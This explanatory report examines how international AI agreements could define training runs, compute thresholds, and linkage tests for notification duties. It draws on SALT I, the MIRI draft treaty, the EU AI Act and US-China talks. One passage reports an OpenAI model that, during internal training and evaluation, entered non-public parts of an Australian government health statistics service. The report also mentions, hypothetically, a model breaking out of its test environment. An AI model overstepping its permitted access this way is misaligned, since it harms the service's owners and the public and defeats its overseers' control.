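# Defining covered activities in AI agreements: how notification duties attach to training and deployment

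## What a notification duty has to specify

A notification duty requires one party to an agreement to formally tell another about something it does or plans to do. States have exchanged such notices for decades about missile launches, military exercises and nuclear accidents. Researchers have proposed that governments also notify each other, or a common body, when a developer under their jurisdiction trains or deploys a very large AI model. No binding agreement between states is known to require this, and the treaty texts on the subject are proposals.

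What a notification duty covers depends on its wording. If an agreement covers "training a model above a certain size", someone has to settle what counts as training, how to measure size, whether two runs count as one, and which state is responsible for a company that works in several. A covered activity is one that the agreement's text makes subject to a duty. A covered system is the AI model, or the product built on one, that the duties apply to.

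### The life of a model

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is computation that sets or changes those numbers. Engineers count computation, or "compute", in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Because the totals are so large, people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros).

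The developer first pre-trains the model, adjusting its parameters until it predicts huge quantities of text and other data well. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scored well. In the evaluation stage, the developer and sometimes outside testers then measure what the model can do. Internal deployment is the developer's use of the model within its own organisation, for instance to write code or run experiments. On release, the developer gives customers access through an app or a programming interface, or publishes the parameters for anyone to download.

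After a model is released, its developer, or anyone else who holds the parameters, can produce derived models by training it further, enlarging it or merging it with another model. A developer can also produce a derived model through distillation, which means training a second, usually smaller, model on the outputs of the first.

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs without changing its parameters. Everyday use is inference, and so is most evaluation. The same chips can do both inference and training, so an observer cannot tell which is happening just from seeing that a data centre is busy.

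In practice, the stages above can overlap or repeat. Staff may use an early version of a model while reinforcement learning continues, and a model that has been evaluated may go back for more training. A duty that attaches to "the training run" or "the deployment" therefore has to specify a moment in this process, even though there is often no clear one to choose.

### Kinds of duty and kinds of notice

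An agreement can impose three kinds of duty on its parties. A duty to notify lets a party act as long as it tells the others. A duty to accept verification requires it to let others check that its notices are accurate and complete. A duty to stay under a limit forbids the activity beyond some point, even if the party reports it.

Drafters can combine these duties or keep them separate. The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on reducing the risk of nuclear war consists largely of duties to notify and consult, and sets no ceiling on weapons. The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 set ceilings and left each side to check the other with its own satellites and similar means. All three duties need definitions, though a gap does different harm in each. Other parties can see an activity that escapes a limit, but they don't hear of one that escapes a notification duty, so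 that gap is harder to discover and fix.

Notice of an activity also differs from notice of an incident, and the 1971 agreement requires both. Article 2 requires immediate notice of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Article 4 requires advance notice of planned missile launches that will extend beyond the launching party's territory towards the other party. Notice of an activity is given even when everything is going to plan, which lets the recipient know what the other side is doing before anything goes wrong. For AI, an incident notice would report that a model had broken out of its test environment, while an activity notice would report the training of that model.

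### The parts of a clause

A clause that requires notice of an activity has to settle seven matters. The 1971 launch clause shows that a drafter can settle them briefly when the activity is simple.

| Part | What it settles | The launch clause of 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The kind of act that the duty covers | Missile launches |
| Trigger | The fact that brings the duty into force | The planned flight leaves national territory towards the other party |
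| Linkage test | When an act is connected closely enough to a covered one to carry its duties | None |
| Responsible party | Who must give the notice | The launching state |
| Timing | How early or how late the notice may come | "In advance", with no number of hours |
| Content | The facts that the notice must contain | Article 4 lists none |
| Recipient | Who receives it | The other party |

"Linkage test" is a descriptive label rather than a settled legal term. The launch clause could do without a linkage test because a launch is a single event carried out by a single party, and radar and satellites can detect it. They can't detect the building of an AI model, which is spread over several computations, sometimes over several companies and countries, and may take years. A trigger such as a compute threshold therefore works only with a rule about what to add up and a rule about which company's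 work belongs to which state.

### The cost of an undefined term

SALT I shows what can happen when negotiators leave a central word undefined. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It froze the number of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles, and Article II barred converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for modern "heavy" ones. The United States wanted to limit the largest Soviet missiles, which could carry the most destructive payloads.

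The two delegations never agreed on what "heavy" meant. On the day of signature, the American side stated for the record that it would treat as heavy any missile with a volume significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in service on either side. The Soviet side did not accept this definition. They did agree on a narrower rule, that neither side would significantly increase the dimensions of its silos, with a maximum increase of 10 to 15 per cent.

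The Soviet Union then replaced many of its SS-11 missiles, the largest of the light class in 1972, with the SS-19, which was much bigger and could carry several times the load. By the American reading, the SS-19 was a heavy missile. The United States raised the matter in early 1975 in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body for questions of compliance, but it could not allege a breach because its reading rested on a unilateral statement, which did not bind the Soviet Union. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, defined a heavy missile as one with a greater launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the load it can deliver) than the heaviest light missile either side had deployed at the date of signature. That missile was the SS-19, so the treaty classed as light a missile that the Americans had wanted to count as heavy, and used it to set the upper limit for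 light missiles.

In an AI clause, one party's own understanding of a term does not protect that party, however clearly it announces that understanding. Negotiators who define a term late may also have to fit the definition around whatever a party has built in the meantime.

### Where diplomacy stands

The closest governments have come to a notification arrangement for AI is a proposed channel between the United States and China for reporting incidents. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and then said that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports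 that Bessent did not explain how the system would work. China's commerce ministry counted the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue and placed it within the two countries' existing trade consultations, according to a state television report republished by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 as *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) notes that Xi's state visit to Washington later that week ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government published a statement, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The statements match closely, except that the Chinese text provides for a communication channel for "AI incidents" and the American one for "SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the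 term, but the Chinese text keeps "AI". The difference hardly matters in a press release, but it could matter in a binding clause, because researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A party that wanted to narrow its duties could argue that the word covered no existing system.

Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists two agenda items, sharing testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Bessent also expected the talks to cover human authority over consequential decisions. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary listed neither human authority over such decisions nor the testing of models before release.

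Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China also promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, while the American side had not yet published an account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when they would be negotiated. Trump also told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal guardrails. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according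 to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which credits Reuters.

Bessent also said that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. "Major" is undefined here, as "heavy" was in 1972. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and how anyone would monitor compliance.

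*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue. The report was published before that date, and whether the round took place is unconfirmed.

The public statements on the channel give very little detail on the seven parts of a clause. The recipient is the other government, though nobody has named an office. The only indication of timing is Bessent's expectation that warnings will be swift. The trigger has changed from one account to the next. September's proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security, the two statements covered AI or SI incidents without qualification, and the November account covered serious incidents involving a country's own models. Stephen Wu, an investor AFP consulted for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident would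 mean "a stolen model? an AI-enabled intrusion? a market crash?"

OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company said it had no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the American government might have owed a notice under the widest of these wordings but none under the narrowest. The government would also have depended on OpenAI to tell it about the incident. Lim and Kok cite Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who considers the absence of the private sector a gap in the plan.

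Still, there is a case for starting loosely. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the mechanism requires only that both sides admit to shared vulnerabilities, not that they build strategic trust beforehand. That is a fair defence for a hotline, since a needless call does little harm. It is weaker for a duty to report activities, because each notice gives a rival information about one's own programme, and a party therefore has every reason to read the text narrowly. The channel could carry a warning that a model had escaped control, but neither statement obliges anyone to report the run that trained it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

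### The texts that contain definitions

No treaty offers settled wording, so the details come from one proposal and three domestic instruments. The domestic instruments place duties on companies, so a treaty that borrowed from them would have to extend those duties to states.

- **The MIRI draft.** The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligence, published a complete draft treaty in November 2025, with a companion version online. It would ban the largest training runs, place smaller ones under supervision and require registration of covered chip clusters, meaning groups of AI chips above a set size. It has no legal force.
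- **The EU AI Act.** This regulation is binding law. Its duties for general-purpose models, those able to perform a wide range of tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025, and they include notice to the European Commission of models above a compute threshold. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain how it reads those duties. They do not bind the courts.
- **The US Commerce Department's proposed rule.** In September 2024 the department proposed that companies report large training runs and computing clusters to it. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.
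- **California's SB 53.** This state law has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most compute-intensive models to publish safety information and to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office. Unlike the US-China statements, it defines the incidents that it covers.

### A running example

We can compare the rules using a hypothetical case in which an agreement requires each party to give notice of training at 10^25 FLOP. A developer and its subsidiary then do the following.

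| Step | Who and where | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of the main model | The developer, at home | 8×10^24 FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning on the main model | The subsidiary, in a leased data centre abroad | 4×10^24 FLOP |
| Distillation of a smaller model from the result | The developer | 2×10^24 FLOP |
| Research use of the main model, for months before release | The developer's staff | Inference only |

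No single computation reaches 10^25 FLOP. The two runs that produced the main model total 1.2×10^25 FLOP, and the distillation brings the total to 1.4×10^25. Whether any party must give notice, and which party, depends on terms the hypothetical agreement has not yet defined.

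## Which training runs count, and how their size is measured

The developer in the running example begins with one pre-training run of 8×10^24 FLOP. Whether a state must report that run depends on how the agreement defines training, how it counts operations and where it sets the threshold. The existing texts differ on all three.

### What counts as training

The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has the fullest definition. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters "using gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play (in which a model improves by competing against itself) and, if they update parameters, large searches for the best training settings.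 *Article II* of the companion version, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same wording. Under this definition, a process that optimises parameters counts as a training run whatever the developer calls it and whatever the model is for.

The US Commerce Department's proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2024), defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". This definition doesn't mention parameters, so its limits are less clear. A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed, and a lawyer could argue that it has learned from data. The department's examples, such as unsupervised pre-training and reinforcement learning from human feedback, suggest that it did not mean to include this, but the list is explicitly open-ended.

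The EU AI Act uses the total compute for each model instead of defining a training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that this total includes all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The Act's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material that a model has written. Generating synthetic data changes no parameters, so it would not be a training run under the MIRI draft if a developer did it separately.

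Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines use a lower threshold to decide which models are general-purpose. A model qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or certain other outputs, such as images from text. The guidelines allow exceptions, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes their example of a model above 10^23 FLOP that isn't general-purpose because it can competently do little except transcribe speech.

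None of the three texts counts what people add to a model after training. The MIRI draft restricts research into "methods used to create frontier models", but it expressly excludes prompting from that term because prompting does not change parameters. Software tools are not covered either. An article by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, gives the example of Claude Code, in which Anthropic gives its Claude model access to external tools and databases. Claude Code is a far more capable coding assistant than the model alone, and the improvement needed no further training compute.

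*The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that many methods applied after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. A state could therefore report the size of a run accurately and still give the other side a poor idea of the system people end up using. Expanding the definition of "training" to cover tools would be a bad solution, since the parties would then have to give notice of ordinary software updates.

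### The MIRI draft's tiers

The online text sets out its thresholds in *Article IV* on the same website.

| Size of the run | Duty |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | None |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report to the treaty's agency before the run starts, and await approval |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Do not conduct or permit the run |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Do not conduct or permit the run |

Scher and colleagues set the ban threshold slightly below the training compute of models close to the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3×10^24 FLOP. They did not expect models below that level to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a buffer in case algorithms improved.

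The draft's reporting level of 10^22 FLOP is tied to hardware. A run of that size takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep outside monitored facilities under the draft, so hobbyists would be unlikely to pass the level by accident. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about two years on the same chips, even at full speed.

The separate limit on post-training addresses models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of the developers had published their models' parameters. A treaty cannot recall those parameters, but it can try to stop people from making large modifications to them.

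The wording is broader than this purpose requires. The draft defines post-training as any training run after a model's pre-training, whether the model is old or new. Suppose a developer pre-trains a new model with 5×10^23 FLOP, with approval, and then applies 2×10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total is well below 10^24, yet the second run breaks the ban as written. The commentary says the limit is "meant to apply" to models from before the agreement, but the drafters would need to put that restriction in the article itself.

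The existing thresholds are far apart. The pre-training run in the running example uses 8×10^24 FLOP, which is eight times the limit above which the MIRI draft bans training, slightly below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and less than a tenth of the 10^26 operations at which the Commerce proposal would have required a report.

### Estimating the size of a run

A developer can estimate the compute of a run before starting it. For the type of model behind current chatbots, the usual approximation is:

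compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Developers divide training text into tokens, which are mostly words and parts of words. The 6 in the formula comes from two steps. In the forward pass, the model processes a token to make a prediction, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. The backward pass works out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations and so adds about 4. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the parameters in use.

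The main model in the running example has 200 billion parameters, and the developer trains it on about 6.7 trillion tokens:

6 × (2×10^11) × (6.7×10^12) ≈ 8×10^24 FLOP

This sum depends on how operations are counted. Chips can perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it in one step, and a developer who counted that step as a single operation would report 4×10^24. The Commerce proposal prevented this with a note that each such step counts as two operations.

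Someone who doubts the developer's figures can estimate a training run's compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach and the running time. Ten thousand H100s at 40 per cent of top speed would take about 23 days to perform 8×10^24 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* points out that cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, so some of the evidence exists.

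The two methods can give different answers. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them during the backward pass. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. This brings the example's run to 1.07×10^25 FLOP, which is over the hypothetical agreement's threshold, although the finished model is the same.

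### Disputed items in the count

A developer's total depends on several choices, including whether to count repeated calculation and which number format to count in. Chips can work with numbers stored in 32 bits, 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer, and they work faster with shorter numbers. The MIRI draft counts either the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the total in the format used, whichever is higher. It does not explain how to convert between formats, but its measure of chip capacity multiplies the number of operations by their bit length. On that basis, 8×10^24 operations at 8 bits equal only 4×10^24 at 16 bits, and the developer would have to report the higher figure.

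An agreement that counts operations at only one numerical precision may miss large training runs. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. A treaty text under the same title defines FLOP as single-precision (32-bit) operations. Developers now do most of their training at 16 bits or fewer, so a party could argue from the literal definition that a huge modern run used hardly any FLOP.

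Whether failed and experimental runs count is harder to settle. Developers test settings on small models, abandon runs that go badly and train several versions before choosing one. Suppose the developer in the example first trained 50 test models at 2×10^22 FLOP each, and also abandoned an early attempt at the main model after 2×10^24 FLOP. Adding this work to the final run gives 1.1×10^25 FLOP, which crosses the threshold, while the final run alone does not.

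The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published guidance in 2024 on measuring training compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) report in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that the Forum recommends counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches and repeated calculations. They object that a developer could then move much of a project's compute into exempt activities. Their first principle is to count everything the developer spends on developing the model, including branches it later discards.

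Casper and colleagues have the better case where a developer has a reason to understate the size of a training run. But their rule needs a boundary, because companies also do basic research that may feed into many models or none. Casper and colleagues accept that some of this research will remain a grey area. The Forum's narrower count is easier to calculate and check, which matters when the person checking works for a rival government. A treaty could use the narrow count for its threshold, set the threshold lower to compensate, and require the wider figure in the notice.

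The EU's wording falls between these positions. An abandoned run was "intended to enhance" something, but a provider could argue that it contributed nothing to the model that reached the market. The Commission's guidelines have an annex on what providers should estimate and how.

Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out of the compute count any work that only reduces risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material from the training data or testing for national security risks. Otherwise, a developer close to a threshold could cut its safety work to stay below it. They recognise that companies may label ordinary improvements as safety work, so they would require an itemised report justifying each exemption in a way an auditor can check. The EU wording may lead to a similar result, since an activity that only makes a model safer isn't meant to enhance its capabilities. Casper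 and colleagues agree with the Forum that developers should be allowed to use reasonable estimates when exact figures are unavailable.

Reinforcement learning also complicates measurement, because generating the model's attempts at a task is inference, and only the updates after scoring change the parameters. By the same approximation as before, generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes about 6. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the compute. If it keeps only one attempt in four, it generates four tokens for each one it trains on, and generation accounts for 8 of every 14 operations, or 57 per cent.

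The subsidiary's reinforcement learning run of 4×10^24 FLOP splits into 2.3×10^24 for generating attempts and 1.7×10^24 for updates. If the agreement adds the run to the pre-training, the total is 1.2×10^25 with generation and 9.7×10^24 without it, so the total exceeds the threshold only if generation counts. The MIRI draft lists reinforcement learning as a whole among its training processes, which favours counting the attempts. The EU's wording also favours counting them, because the attempts serve to improve the model. A treaty should still state expressly that they count. It should also mention reward models, which developers train separately to do the scoring. Epoch AI notes that building them can take a lot of compute and that existing rules do not count it.

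Casper and colleagues also propose a spending threshold that would trigger the duty even when a run falls below the compute threshold. Text written by people is expensive but uses almost no compute, while machine-generated text is cheap but uses a lot, so a developer could stay under a threshold based on only one measure by switching the kind of text it uses. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million. As chips become cheaper, a cost condition like this stops covering runs of a size it once covered.

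### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research in which better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, it takes log 10 ÷ log g years to fall tenfold. The table also includes a factor of six per year to show how much the result depends on the rate.

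| Yearly saving | Time to a tenfold saving | Time to a hundredfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match today's 10^25 FLOP model with 10^24 FLOP in about two years, and the hypothetical agreement would no longer require notice. The hundredfold column applies to the MIRI draft, whose ban and reporting thresholds are a factor of 100 apart. After 4.2 years, a model as capable as one that now takes 10^24 FLOP would need only 10^22, and anyone could train it without telling the agency. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, a much heavier demand than limiting the size of runs. They hope monitoring medium-sized runs would reveal any progress made despite the restrictions.

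These rates are highly uncertain averages. Ho and colleagues estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind current language models), cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Nobody can schedule changes to a threshold in advance to match inventions like that. The figures also depend on which measure of performance the researchers hold constant, and a saving that works for one type of model may not work for another.

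Falling compute prices have the opposite effect. More developers can afford a run of a given size, so a fixed threshold covers more of them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* counts two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and over 200 by the time it was published. An old threshold can therefore require more and more notices about unremarkable models while missing capable ones that took less compute to train.

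### Whether compute is worth counting

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made a broader argument against compute thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, written while President Biden's order on AI was still in force. He argues that compute is a cost, which companies try to cut whether or not a law gives them another reason. American banking law, by contrast, treats banks differently according to the capital they hold, and banks generally want to grow, so they have less reason to stay under a threshold. Ball expects that a government that keeps raising its compute threshold will end up watching only the largest firms, while smaller ones reach the same capabilities soon afterwards with less compute. If the government leaves the threshold unchanged, he argues, much of the industry will eventually fall under supervision.

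Epoch AI objects that the same amount of compute does not always produce the same gain in capability. It compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had additional training in reasoning and spends longer on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1-high scored 77 per cent. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though it cannot be certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o or how much compute OpenAI used. The longer answers account for part of the gain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it does show that a small addition to total compute can come with a large change in capability. Epoch AI doubts that adjusting the number would be enough, because training methods are changing and researchers do not know how they interact.

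The case for compute thresholds starts from the need for something a government can measure before a model exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting model, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. Heim and Koessler (2024), quoted by Casper and colleagues, argue that compute correlates with capabilities and risks, and that it can be quantified, measured early and verified from outside. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* adds that a threshold spares small companies and universities, which can't afford runs of this size. It treats the threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, not as a measure of danger.

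The two sides are closer on notification than on regulation. Ball wanted governments to stop using thresholds to trigger model regulation but was willing to keep reporting requirements at the largest scales. Epoch AI accepts that developers decide in advance roughly how much compute to use, that auditors can check the amount afterwards, and that the most capable models will probably still come from the largest budgets.

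Compute is a reasonable trigger for a duty to notify, as long as the threshold is low. If the duty covers a harmless run, the developer loses some confidentiality and a few officials have to read the notice, which is a small harm compared with missing a dangerous run. A ban needs a more exact trigger because it prevents every harmless run it covers. Even a low threshold will miss a capable model built with very little compute, unless the parties set it so low that they have to report almost every run.

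### Who may move the threshold

An agreement that relies on a numerical threshold needs someone with the power to change that threshold. In the EU, the Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers the Act gives it. It can also change what the law covers by issuing guidance on how to interpret it. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison, the Commission's working paper suggested a figure of 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models. The final guidelines, published later the same year, raised the figure to 10^23 without an amendment to the Act.

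The Commerce proposal left updates to the department. It also shows a different risk, because its threshold depended on a presidential order that the next president revoked.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the job of updating thresholds to a technical body. In both versions of the MIRI draft, the head of that body can change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless an Executive Council approves it.

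The versions differ over who sits on the council and how it votes. In the paper by Scher and colleagues, its first members are the United States and China, and each has a veto. In *Article III* of the online version, on the book's website, the council has 15 states and decides by majority if it cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to change the limit for every party, even if the United States or China voted against the change.

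It is hard to imagine either government accepting that. A lower threshold could make a run illegal while it was under way, and a party that was behind would have good reason to vote for a lower threshold. The technical staff would also come under pressure from states and companies, which know more about their own training methods than the staff do. The veto protects the parties from such surprises, but it also lets a state with a large run in progress block any change that would cover it. After 30 days the old threshold returns, even if everyone on the technical staff believes it is out of date.

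Control over the counting rules matters nearly as much as control over the threshold. If a technical body decides that repeated calculations count, the total for a run that repeats its whole forward pass rises from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token. For that run, the decision has the same effect as lowering a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to 7.5×10^24. The MIRI draft allows the head of the technical body to propose changes to technical definitions, but reserves the immediate 30-day power for thresholds, chip clusters and the limits on research. An agreement that requires consent for a new threshold but leaves the counting method to guidance would lose much of the protection that consent provides.

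Some researchers would avoid repeated votes by writing the threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms as economists adjust prices for inflation. The limit might be 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency, for example, and the raw figure would fall each year as methods improved. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* warns that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute. Whoever published the annual efficiency index would set the threshold, so the parties would have to agree on that body and its method before signing.

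## When separate runs and derived models are treated as one

A training run can stay below a threshold and still produce a system that the parties meant to cover. The run may build on earlier work, so that its own compute is only the last portion of what went into the model, or it may be one part of a project divided among several teams or companies. Both happen in the running example, where the subsidiary continues training a model that its parent began and the parent then distils a smaller model from the result. A linkage test therefore has to trace which parameters and outputs went into a model and establish who was working with whom. Most of the evidence of who was working together is in contracts and company records.

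*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines techniques that improve a model while saving training compute, and for each technique proposes a change to the threshold rules. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote while President Biden's executive order was still in force, so they compare its threshold of 10^26 operations with the EU's 10^25. All but one of the techniques reuse earlier training. The exception is spending more compute on each answer, which happens at inference, and no existing threshold regime attaches a duty to inference, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

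### Fine-tuning

Suppose a developer has a model somewhat below the threshold and wants a better one. Training a bigger model from scratch would require notice, but the developer can instead continue training its existing model, on general data, in a second run that is also below the threshold. If the agreement looks at each run alone, neither requires notice, even if together they exceed the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos found that the executive order, unlike the EU AI Act, left this point open.

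However, they don't want regulators to count all fine-tuning. It typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15 per cent of the compute used to train the original model, whether in one run or several combined.

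The 15 per cent comes from a scaling law, an equation that researchers fit to many training runs to predict a model's error from its compute. In the version they use, error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15. They treat a 2 per cent fall in error as the smallest that stands out from random variation, and then work out how much extra compute it takes:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

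A developer needs 14.4 per cent more compute for a detectable improvement, a figure rounded up to 15 per cent to avoid false alarms.

The calculation concerns error in predicting text, but a little of the right training can change a model's abilities by much more. Pistillo and Villalobos mention one exception, a method that greatly improved performance on particular tasks using 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pre-training compute. Reasoning training has since provided others. Epoch AI reports that the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 per cent after reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. The 15 per cent rule would count that run, but not the extra training behind OpenAI's o1 if Epoch AI is right that it took less than 10 per cent.

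For large developers, this gap may be closing. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. A company that uses a lot of compute for post-training will exceed the exemption's 15 per cent limit. The exemption would still let a developer pre-train a model to just below 10^25 FLOP and add almost 15 per cent without giving notice. This raises the effective threshold to 1.15×10^25 FLOP, a small error that the parties could offset by setting a lower threshold.

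Pistillo and Villalobos also claim that their rule would bring models of 1.5×10^25 FLOP within the American threshold of 10^26. This doesn't follow from adding the runs together, because such a model would need another 8.5×10^25 FLOP of training to reach the threshold, nearly six times its original training compute.

### Distillation and other reuse

Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher", with two related techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, the student also learns from a teacher but can surpass it. In reincarnation, a developer uses a previously trained system to train a new one faster.

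Pistillo and Villalobos's evidence for the savings is mixed. One kickstarted system matched the performance of a system trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnation saved a factor of 10 to 15 when the new system only had to match the old one, and a factor of 2 to 5 when it had to do better. Distilling the language model MiniMA from a Llama 2 model took a fiftieth of the compute. They estimate a saving of up to about ten times from examples like these.

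That figure is very rough. Some of the examples are based on model size instead of training compute, and a small student model is often weaker than its teacher. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Epoch AI plots only one comparison between distilled and ordinary language models of equal performance, and in it the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

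Pistillo and Villalobos propose two fixes. The first would cover a student model whenever its teacher was above the threshold, even if the developer had never released the teacher. The second would divide the threshold by ten for any model that relies on reuse, which would lower the EU's threshold to 10^24 FLOP. Either would cover the distilled model in the running example, since its teacher took 1.2×10^25 FLOP to train and its own training run took 2×10^24.

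The European Commission has since taken the opposite approach. Pistillo and Villalobos had found nothing on model reuse in the AI Act, but under the Commission's later guidelines, developers who distill a model need not count the compute used to train the teacher model. A company could therefore train a huge teacher, keep it for internal use and sell a student whose compute count excludes the teacher's training. This omission is important because distillation is now routine. Epoch AI notes that Meta made the small and medium versions of Llama 4 by distilling them from a larger model, Behemoth.

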